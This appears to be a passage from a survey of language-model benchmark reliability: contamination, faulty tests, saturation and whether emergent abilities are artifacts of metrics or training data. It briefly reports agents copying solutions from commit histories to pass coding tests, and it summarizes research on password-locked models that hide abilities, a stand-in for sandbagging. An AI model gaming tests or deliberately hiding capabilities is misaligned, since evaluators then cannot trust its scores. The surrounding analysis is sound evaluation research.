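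The same study shows how practice can raise a benchmark score without memorization. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model solved some DeepSWE tasks it had failed before, and its median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98. A habit of checking every requirement would probably help on MaxxBench too, so altered tasks would not reveal this kind of practice.

The altered scores may also misstate how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks. A model that remembers the original solution may only need to adapt it, so 68.0% could be too high. It could also be too low if memory misleads the model, as when Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following an old rule that the edited task contradicted. Testing its predecessor, Kimi K3, on both versions would help explain the gap between the original and altered scores. If the additional training had raised the score on the original tasks much more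 than on the altered ones, greater difficulty alone would be a less convincing explanation.

### Do the strongest closed models drop too?

Both models in the replication have public weights. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores for closed models on an old and a new version of another coding benchmark. Maintainers of open-source projects set that benchmark's criteria for an acceptable solution.

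| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

These drops are weak evidence of contamination by themselves, because Cognition deliberately made the new version harder. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and its grading is stricter. The unequal sizes of the drops seem to be stronger evidence, but a harder test can also widen the gaps between models that scored similarly on an easier one.

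As in ConStat, the other models' scores can show how large a drop to expect. SWE-2 has the lowest score on the new version, just below Muse Wonder. Judging by the other five models, a score that low should correspond to about 47% on the old version. SWE-2 scored 50.0%, so only about 3 points of its 26-point drop are unexplained. Gemini 4 Argon dropped by 21 points, but its old score is almost exactly what its new score would predict. Five reference models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and an excess of 3 points could easily be chance. Still, the calculation shows how misleading a raw drop can be when the new test is harder.

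### When the tests are faulty

Comparisons between tests are also unreliable if the tests mark correct solutions as failures. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, had many such faults. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

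An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that were not in the task description, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass.

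A lenient test raises every model's score, while a test that requires an unstated detail lowers the scores of models that haven't memorized the original solution. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and noted that some tests required a class to have exactly the same name as in the original code. If those tasks can be passed only through memorization or luck, a model relying on neither could score at most 76–85%. The record of 80.3% falls within that range, so the score alone doesn't show whether memorization contributed to it.

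The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Such copying inflates scores even when no solutions have leaked into the training data, so a drop on a new test that blocks it could be mistaken for evidence of contamination.

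A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), followed in October. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731, about two thirds. A second engineer tested each revised description by solving the task from the text alone. The new procedure blocks all network access except the connection to the model, so agents cannot look up the original fixes.

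The best agents solve 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. Scores on a cleaned-up test can therefore be higher than on the old one, although newer models probably account for some of the increase. The agents may still have relied on memory, because blocking the network prevents a model from looking up a solution but not from recalling one it learned in training.

The revision also shows how much work it takes to make a fair coding test. Lo and Lo had to update the tests for 89 tasks. If a tenth of the altered tasks had new faults that made correct solutions fail, those faults could account for about half of the drop in each model's score.

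### Do private tests last longer?

A benchmark's creators can also try to prevent leaks by keeping the questions private. If leaks were the main reason models' scores converge near the top, private benchmarks should stay useful for longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 text benchmarks and found no significant difference between public and private ones.

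They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer distinguishes reliably between the best models. To measure this, they compare the highest score, s₁, with the fifth-highest, s₅, and divide the difference by an estimate of its uncertainty:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n],

saturation index = exp(−R²),

where n is the number of test items. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the scores on a 10,000-item test are 90% and 88%, R is about 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation.

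Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n, because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise dominate the comparison. As a result, the index measures how close the scores are more than whether the difference could be chance. In the example, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points, so a difference of 2 points would be far too large for chance to explain.

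By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Larger tests were less saturated. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, although the trend with age was not statistically significant in the direct comparison. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not keep a benchmark useful once its general character is widely known. Their conclusion fits the evidence on training on the test task, since a developer can write questions similar to those in a private test and train a model on them.

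But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a large difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study also measured saturation at only one point in time, so it doesn't establish that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

Saturation also doesn't measure leakage. Scores can converge because all the best models have mastered the task, which would happen on a private test too. A leak that helps only one model can make a benchmark look less saturated, because it moves that model's score away from the others. The result could therefore hold even if leaks badly distort some public scores and keeping a test private prevents leaks completely.

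A more direct test would be to split a pool of questions at random into two halves and publish only one. The halves would differ in difficulty only by chance, so if models released after publication did better on the public half, the likely cause would be leaks or training aimed at those particular questions. Practice on similar questions would raise scores on both halves equally.

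## Does the choice of metric create emergent abilities?

A benchmark score depends on the scoring rule as well as on the questions and the training data. Many scoring rules give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University argued that this explains many emergent abilities. It does explain some, notably in arithmetic, but MMLU scores still jump under a scoring rule without a threshold.

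### The original evidence

Wei and colleagues collected published results instead of training new models. The few-shot results came from five model families: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For some of the tasks, the table gives the scale at which models first did clearly better than chance.

| Task | Family | Parameters | Pretraining compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
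| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (meanings of a word) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Abilities can emerge at different scales in different model families, even on the same test. On an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, GPT-3 models began to score above zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and LaMDA models only at about 10²³. The charts also have large gaps. No GPT-3 model has between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the GPT-3 results can't show whether MMLU accuracy jumped at some point in that range or climbed steadily through it.

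The Word in Context benchmark shows why forecasters found this troubling. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. Its developers suspected the model's architecture and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change because it was larger, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what more scale would do.

At the time, even the largest models scored no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues considered these tasks prime candidates for abilities that would emerge in future models. They also warned that risks could emerge, such as inadvertent deception or the ability to produce harmful content. If such abilities can appear without warning, neither a regulator nor a company planning an expensive training run can rely on tests of today's models to judge whether the next one will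 be safe.

### How a harsh metric makes a jump

Suppose a model must write a five-token answer and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is correct, so the model's expected accuracy is p⁵. The expected number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p).

| p | Exact-match accuracy | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
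| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase adds 14 points of accuracy, while the second adds 42.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combined this effect with the smooth scaling of loss. If the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, then

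p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and accuracy on L tokens ≈ p^L.

These formulas contain no abrupt changes, but on a chart with a logarithmic scale for N, accuracy on long answers stays close to zero and then rises steeply.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with p = 0.2 gets the whole answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. A reader of the chart would conclude that the model can't do the task. Having few large models also makes the jump look sharper, because the chart then leaves out most of the increase in accuracy.

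The researchers acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. In a sum, for example, a carrying mistake can make the next digit wrong too. The formula is therefore an approximation, and they went on to test it.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

The first test used the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied 2-digit numbers and added 4-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on accuracy.

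Four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth, especially with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Better evidence is that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts.

In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, the researchers found that more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. How much this shows depends on how common the two metrics are. If most BIG-Bench tasks used them, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metrics had no effect. The researchers also point out that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, some combinations will show a jump in score by chance.

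The researchers then deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. One set of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Another set of models learned to classify handwritten characters, and a jump appeared when a model scored only if it got three in a row right.

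These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it did so in any particular language model. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only "some previously claimed" ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

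### Whole answers matter

A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer, so the rise from 3% to 59% is a real change in what the model is good for, even if nothing abrupt happened inside it. The same is true of a dangerous task that requires every step to succeed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want.

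Their argument still makes the rise less mysterious. Someone who measures p in small models and extrapolates it can calculate roughly when exact-match accuracy will rise sharply. For long tasks, though, the estimate of p must be very precise, because an error of less than one percentage point could make a nearly useless model look useful. If a task has 1,000 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, it will succeed 0.004% of the time with p = 0.99 and 37% of the time with p = 0.999.

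Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully refuted the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose one label.

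### The Brier score

Multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold of its own. A model gets no credit until the correct option becomes its first choice, however close it comes. The Brier score avoids this by using the probabilities the model assigns to all the options:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)²,

where n is the number of questions, qᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model answers the photosynthesis question with a probability of 0.4 for "Chloroplast" and 0.2 for each of the other three options. Its score is (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75.

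Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied the Brier score to BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump in accuracy, and the jumps disappeared. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) objected that a model's Brier score can fall without the model getting better at the task. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with full confidence averages 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score halves to 0.75, even though it is no better at answering the questions. Only a score below 0.75 on such a test is better than guessing.

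Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks in the Stanford paper's chart. If they are right, the smooth curves hid a jump instead of removing one. Their calculation relies on the published scores having been divided by the number of options, which they inferred because one score would otherwise have been implausibly low.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored their own collection of models on MMLU with the Brier score, performance still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. The same happened on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when the models had to choose a letter. With cloze evaluation, in which the model never sees the list of options, performance rose more smoothly, even though the metric was ordinary accuracy. On these benchmarks, changing the question format smoothed the curve more than changing the metric did.

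### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues also looked for jumps in their own models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute.

Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks of the same types, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Measuring the probability of the correct option or the Brier score on the two multiple-choice benchmarks in this group gave the same threshold.

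They therefore propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This is compatible with the older charts. With a fixed amount of text, loss falls with size as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, and N₀ and a are positive constants. If an ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at the size

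N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a).

With invented values of L∞ = 1.7 and a = 0.25 and a threshold of η = 2.2, the ability appears at 16 × N₀ parameters. If better training data raised the threshold to 2.3, the ability would appear at 7.7 × N₀, less than half the size. A slight change in the threshold can therefore greatly change the model size at which an ability appears.

This experiment could not show whether training data moves the threshold, because all the models trained on the same mixture. It does suggest that the threshold doesn't depend only on how many word problems a model has seen. Larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so they would have passed 2.2 after seeing fewer word problems than smaller ones. Du and colleagues also point out that the 2.2 figure is specific to this corpus and tokenizer.

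Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions may not explain the jump in MMLU scores, because scores on RACE, a reading test that uses a similar format with solved examples in the prompt, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer and a larger group published *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), which examines where predictability is lost between pretraining loss and a benchmark score. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and checked how closely the result on each question followed pretraining compute.

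On ARC-Challenge, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, among everything it could write next, was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Dividing this probability by the total probability of all the listed options, as scoring requires, reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the relationship again.

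Accuracy and Brier score both depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If one wrong option gets all of the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. To predict either metric, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this need, because the changes don't cancel out.

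This finding weakens the earlier paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but like accuracy, it depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the incorrect answer options.

### Luck in training

Most scaling charts show one trained model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not.

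Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after that. The chance of success rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model at each size could easily see failure, failure, success, and report a jump. Other seeds could produce a smoother trend. In the addition experiment, the average over many runs rose much more gradually than the most common result.

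The clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which has no threshold, so a harsh metric did not create them. On this view, the jump is real because individual models either learn the method or fail to, but it does not have to happen at one fixed size.

The researchers found similar clusters on MMLU. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for each share of MMLU questions. With 5%, most runs scored close to zero because the models did not produce valid answers. With 10%, some runs failed in the same way and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs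 scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large reliably reached that level with 10%.

More task data therefore had much the same effect as a larger model. But the experiment mostly measured whether a damaged model could relearn the answer format, which is a much narrower ability than answering exam questions.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Pythia models to find when abilities appear. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, and each size was trained from ten random starting points. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average and failed less often.

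At the same moment, some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction, began to attend to the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the improvement. This is good evidence of an abrupt internal change, but the models were small and the tasks were far simpler than MMLU.

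### Forecasts and definitions

Later reviews offer limited support for forecasting task performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how well pretraining loss in small models predicts task performance in larger ones. Results closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce such irregularities but do not eliminate them. It also cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds to capability, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

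Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. The definition by Wei and colleagues does not require an ability to appear abruptly, whereas Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use the term for sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs. In the original charts, GPT-3's addition looks emergent by the first definition but not by the second, since its errors declined steadily. Neither definition depends on what the models trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Rogers and Luccioni, who question the usual definition and want researchers to relate the training data to the test data before calling an ability emergent.

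### What is left for training data to explain

After the Stanford paper, a jump in exact-match accuracy can no longer count as evidence of an abrupt change inside a model. A researcher who suspects such a change has to show it using a metric that gives partial credit and enough test questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

But the argument assumes that p rises smoothly and does not explain why p is higher in one model than in another. Suppose two models used the same compute, but one saw many more sums in training. If this gives it a p of 0.9 instead of 0.7, its accuracy on five-token answers is 59% instead of 17%. A strict metric can make a modest difference in practice with sums look like a new ability. The metric and the training data then both contribute to the jump.

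On MMLU, the metric explains less of the jump. The jump persists under the Brier score but fades when models no longer have to choose an answer letter. Practice with the multiple-choice format is therefore a plausible cause, despite the contrary result on RACE. Testing this requires changing the training data while keeping the metric fixed. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the point of emergence moved to much smaller models.

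## What happens to emergence when every model is trained on the task?

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older models on multiple-choice questions, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about a seventeenth of the compute needed before. The jump in the usual chart therefore does not mark a fixed scale below which models know nothing that MMLU tests. It is less clear whether the training brought out knowledge the small models already had or taught them something new.

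### The shift on MMLU and GSM8K

For this experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the models from before November 2023, which had probably seen less task data than newer ones. They tested the models repeatedly during fine-tuning and refitted their regression each time to estimate the point of emergence.

Before fine-tuning, MMLU accuracy rose above chance at about 10²² FLOPs, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The examples contain roughly 20 million tokens, or one for every 15,000 tokens of Pythia's pretraining data.

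The researchers also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The line explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning (R² = 0.63) and 95% afterwards. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on mathematics problems also moved the point of emergence to smaller models and made the trend straighter.

The researchers write that emergence "disappears gradually", but their MMLU figures show only that the point of emergence moves. The two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, were trained with less than 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the fitted curve still predicts chance accuracy for them. A straight line can explain 95% of the variation even if the trend bends at low compute, as long as few models are below the bend.

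Random differences between training runs also make the new point of emergence uncertain. Baherwani and colleagues found that all the Pythia models they tested with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller ones never did. An estimate based on one model per size could therefore be too high or too low.

### How a steady trend can look like a jump

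*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses the term "symbol binding" for matching a known answer to its letter on a multiple-choice test. One of its example questions states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is. A model that fails this question is more likely to have trouble with the letters than with the facts.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and can match a known answer to its letter with probability f. Otherwise it guesses among four options. Its expected accuracy is

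accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × k × f.

In this invented example, knowledge grows by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Pretraining compute | Answers known (k) | Letter matching (f) | Accuracy | Accuracy if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10% | 0 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 10²² | 20% | 0 | 25% | 40% |
| 10²³ | 30% | 0.8 | 43% | 47.5% |
| 10²⁴ | 40% | 1 | 55% | 55% |

Measured accuracy stays flat and then jumps by 18 points. If fine-tuning teaches every model to match answers to letters, accuracy instead rises in a straight line from the start, even though no model has learned a new fact.

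Some evidence suggests that small models fail in this way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that they are particularly prone to answering A. A model that always answers A scores about 25%, regardless of what it learned in training.

The order in which a single model learns different tasks also fits. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model learned to retrieve facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000 steps. However, ordinary multiple choice took only about 40% more training than sentence completion, far less than a seventeenfold difference in compute.

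The explanation also leaves a smaller jump unexplained. In the table, f rises from 0 to 0.8 in one step, so the ability to match answers to letters itself appears suddenly. This is less alarming than a sudden gain in medical or legal knowledge. An obvious candidate for the cause is the amount of multiple-choice text in the training data.

### Using the shift to forecast

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same shift and used it to predict when larger models would begin to beat chance. They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested versions saved at different stages of pretraining. They measured scale by pretraining loss L, which falls as models improve:

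accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the accuracy before emergence, A is the slope afterwards, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. A higher E means weaker models can already do the task.

The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter versions on different amounts of task data. The more data they used, the higher E became. They described this relationship by

E(D) = k × (log D)ᵃ + C,

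where D is the number of training examples and k, a and C are constants fitted to the results. To forecast when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, such as five for MMLU. They then compared the forecast with the actual results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Forecast error (loss, in nats) | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
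|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

The errors come from forecasts that used all the small-model data. For the last column, the researchers left out the most advanced of the small models until the forecasts failed, meaning they missed by more than 0.1 nats (the unit of loss).

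The forecasts depended on which data the researchers used. When they omitted the three smallest training sets, the error on CoLA rose to 1.5 nats. The GSM8K result of 3.9 times is also a little generous, because a forecast from slightly more advanced models narrowly failed. By comparison, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those were on tasks where small models already beat chance.

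Snell and colleagues also tried their method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of them. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model of that size exists to test the forecast. The forecast corresponds to a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so at this scale an error of 0.1 nats in the loss would greatly change the forecast model size.

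Another experiment by Snell and colleagues shows that pretraining data can also move the point of emergence. The first and second versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. Measured on the same web text, the second version began to beat chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.32, and the first only once its loss had fallen to 2.23. Snell and colleagues' method correctly predicted this order. They attribute the difference to better data, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that datasets with a reputation for quality often just contain more text that resembles the tests.

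### What did fine-tuning change?

The shift has three possible explanations. The small models may already have had the ability, and fine-tuning brought it out. Fine-tuning may have taught them the ability. Or the benchmark may mostly have been measuring skill with its format. The evidence supports different explanations for MMLU and GSM8K.

The small size of the fine-tuning set for MMLU already suggested that the models had learned many of the answers before fine-tuning. The set's content also suggests this. Wang and Heckel note in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that it consists largely of reading-comprehension exercises. Such exercises contain the information needed to answer them, so they are a poor way to learn law or medicine.

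Snell and colleagues also repeated the MMLU experiment with rank-1 LoRA, the most restricted form of LoRA, and the point of emergence moved about as far as with full fine-tuning. For a table of 3,000 by 3,000 parameters, rank-1 LoRA trains 6,000 numbers instead of 9 million. It would be surprising if so few numbers held most of the knowledge needed for MMLU's 57 subjects.

But the knowledge was hard to elicit. Using five solved examples in the prompt instead of none did not change the point of emergence, and neither did prefix tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of artificial tokens to put before the question. If a small model had needed only a hint about the format, one of these methods should have helped.

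The amount of data needed supports a similar conclusion. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there. Fine-tuning on four good examples recovered it almost as well as fine-tuning on 512. Snell and colleagues typically needed a few hundred examples before any of their small models beat chance, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 64,000 for the full shift. The locked models had an advantage because they could already do the whole task, including the format.

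The most likely explanation for the MMLU results therefore combines the three interpretations. Fine-tuning taught the small models to handle multiple-choice questions, which let them use knowledge they already had. Larger models still scored higher after every model had been trained on the format, so MMLU must also measure something besides the ability to handle it.

Format explains much less on GSM8K, as was also true of the newer models' lead. A model that always gives the most common answer in the training set scores only 2.6%, so doing much better requires calculation. The fine-tuning data also contained hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, which could have taught a small model the arithmetic routines it lacked.

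Wang and Heckel found that very little supervision can bring out some mathematical ability in models. They used reinforcement learning to train each model on a single problem with its answer, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each response that agreed with the majority of the model's own 32 attempts. Versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math that others had tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points before this training, but by almost nothing afterwards.

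The base model had seen no worked solutions in this training, so it must already have been able to solve many of the problems. But Qwen2.5-Math was built for mathematics, and a small Pythia model may have had no comparable ability. The two comparisons also differ in more than the training, since the 27-point lead comes from scores that other researchers published under their own test conditions. One tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, which may have taught it something that practice alone could not.

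### How to tell the explanations apart

Higher accuracy after fine-tuning does not show whether a model learned something new or became better at using an ability it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can improve with more data in either case. The training method doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that imitating good solutions can teach a model new behaviour, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour it already had. The paper distinguishes training that makes accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands what the model can reach.

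For MMLU, a researcher could fine-tune small models on multiple-choice questions as trivial as the one about yellow corn. If MMLU scores then rose as much as they did after training on real exam questions, the models had lacked only familiarity with the format. If scores rose much less, the models must have learned something besides the format from the real questions.

For GSM8K, the researcher could let a model that was not trained on the task attempt each problem a thousand times, and check the reasoning as well as the final number. If correct solutions turned up regularly, that would show the model already had the ability, even if it rarely used it. If none turned up, the researcher could fine-tune the model on every kind of problem except, say, percentages. If the model still failed only on percentages, it probably learned the other kinds from the fine-tuning data.

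Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a small model already has. If the model has to be taught the ability, they also need good training material.

### Is emergence just in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, took the opposite approach by giving models less help with the task instead of more. They asked whether large models have emergent abilities other than in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as in few-shot prompting.

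*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments by Lu and colleagues on 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without examples in the prompt, models that had not been tuned to follow instructions did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a task about Hindu mythology, which mainly requires memory, and a task that tests the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models' apparent reasoning abilities depended on in-context learning.

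Instruction-tuned models can do many tasks without examples, which seems to contradict this. But *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) reports that across about 1,000 experiments, these were largely the same tasks that other models could do with examples. Lu and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that instruction tuning lets a model use the same mechanism without examples.

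The overlap is suggestive, but two quite different mechanisms might succeed on the same tasks simply because those tasks are easy with or without examples. Snell and colleagues found that five examples did not move the point of emergence on MMLU, which also suggests that small models lack something besides in-context learning.

Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have made Lu and colleagues' study outdated, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on GSM8K and o3's 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. These scores show that the models are much more capable, but Lu and colleagues asked whether abilities appear without training on the task. Developers trained the newer models on a lot of mathematics and science, so high scores on such tests can't answer that question.

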